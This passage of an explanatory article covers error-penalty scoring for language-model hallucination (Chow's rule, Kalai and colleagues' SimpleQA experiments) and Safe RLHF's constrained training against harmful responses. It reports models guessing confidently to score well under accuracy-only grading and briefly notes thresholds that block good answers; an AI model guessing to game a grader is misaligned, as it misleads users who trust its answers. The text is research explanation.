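With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering at 95% confidence therefore gains an average of half a point, while answering at 80% confidence loses an average of one point.

This is Chow's rule. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and 1/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Multiplying all three losses by 1 − t changes no decision and gives 0, 1 − t and 1. These are Chow's losses when the loss for abstaining, d, is 1 − t. His rule is to answer when q exceeds 1 − d, which equals t.

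Kalai and colleagues don't mention this. The reference list of their 2025 paper includes neither Chow nor Elkan, and they correctly describe the threshold as the result of "a simple calculation". They trace the idea to earlier research on hallucination and to exams that take off marks for wrong answers, such as older versions of the American SAT. The grade is "used without citation". A generous reader could raise it to "cited", because the list includes a 2025 paper by Cheng-Kuang Wu and others with explicit penalties in its prompts.

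They also give the wrong penalty for a threshold of 0.75. They put it at 2, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the right figure. It also calls error penalties "established ideas" and cites earlier work for them. Its grade is "open".

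### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One of them, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Their scores per 100 questions depend heavily on the penalty:

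| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

The model with almost three times as many errors scores higher on accuracy alone, but far lower with a penalty of 1. With that penalty, either model would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Those figures apply the penalty to answers the models had already given. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt and tested four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Telling the models that a wrong answer would lose 1 point raised the average score per question from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so they were still answering too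 many questions on which they were likely to be wrong.

This is a better result than Moon's, whose small open models barely changed their behavior when he moved the threshold. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say whether model size explains the difference in results.

Kalai and colleagues were mainly interested in what the scoring would encourage developers to do. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

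| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated: without and with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thrown it out.

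Putting the threshold in the prompt is much like adjusting a scan-reading model's predictions after training. Kalai and colleagues point out that no single model can be best for every hidden threshold unless it is always right. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can suit them all, and a tester can check whether it adapts.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge most of the proposal's limits. People who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold, so doing well on such a test may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The rule also penalizes every wrong answer equally. Kalai and colleagues note that making up what an acronym stands for is less serious than making up an elevator's weight limit, especially if the made-up limit is too high. A cost matrix could record those differences. They considered it impractical to match penalties to real harm, which depends on the question, the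 application and the user, so they chose an arbitrary number that everyone can see. This makes the grading fair but leaves out the part of cost-sensitive learning that treats some mistakes as worse than others.

Better scoring would not stop a model from acquiring the habit. In the early stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues proved that this alone produces falsehoods, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training has to teach it to abstain, and scoring matters at that stage.

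### A limit on harm

For chatbots, the usual conflict is between being helpful and being harmless. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward to people's choices between responses. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so the person comparing them has to decide at that moment which matters more.

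In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

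The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, with the usual formula for comparisons. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C, which scores more harmful responses higher. An extra term in C's loss uses safety labels to push the score above zero for responses marked harmful and below zero for the rest. The labels are needed to set this zero point because comparisons show only which of two responses is more harmful.

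Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while never giving a response with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues could not enforce that for every possible response, so they settled for an average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses, and d sets how strict the limit is. Training then looks for the model that maximises

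E[R] − λ × (E[C] + d),

while the program raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

Suppose a harmful answer earns 3 more in reward than a refusal and has a cost 2 higher. With λ at 1, the harmful answer scores 1 higher overall, so training encourages it. If the chatbot's average cost is then over the limit and λ rises to 2, the refusal scores 1 higher. Agarwal and colleagues had used the same technique to close gaps in approval rates. It also resembles Neyman-Pearson classification, since the designer chooses a limit on harm and the weight on harm, λ, follows from that limit.

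Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on one of Meta's models, through three rounds of training. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to the training prompts. The share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges' ratings, on the scale used for chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means that the final version would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

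They also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the changing one. Very high and very low values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing λ. This is some evidence for setting a limit instead of a fixed weight, though a finer search between 2 and 5 might have found a better weight.

The constrained objective comes from a different source than Elkan's threshold. Dai and colleagues took it from a 2017 paper on risk in reinforcement learning whose lead author, Yinlam Chow, is not the C. K. Chow known for the reject option.

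The method has two weaknesses that a specialist in error costs would probably notice. First, the average cost can stay within the limit even when one response is disastrous. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Second, the cost model learns mainly from comparisons, so it can misjudge how much worse one response is than another, as in the example of the cushion and the toddler.

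### After Safe RLHF

Several later methods change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal guarantee, which holds with a stated probability, that the trained model will stay within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs and not only their average, which is closer to what the hidden-disaster example requires. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, according to its subtitle, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that take images as well as text.

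The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, takes the same approach as Autor and colleagues. It leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot produces its response. A company could then be stricter with one group of users than another without training two models.

The results for Safe RLHF suggest that costs should not always be left until after training. Dai and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not compare their method with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and then filtered by the cost model, but a rough calculation is possible. A version of their cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified responses correctly as safe or harmful about 86% of the time. Out of 100 of Alpaca's original answers, a filter with that accuracy on both kinds would have let through about 40 of the 47 harmless ones and 8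 of the 53 harmful ones. About 16% of the answers users saw would still have been harmful, compared with 2.45% after Safe RLHF training.

A stricter threshold would have caught more harmful answers but also blocked more good ones. The scan reader doesn't have this problem because it only outputs a probability and a label, and changing the threshold changes the label. A chatbot also has to write the answer, and if it has never learned to write a safe and useful one, a threshold can only stop it from answering.
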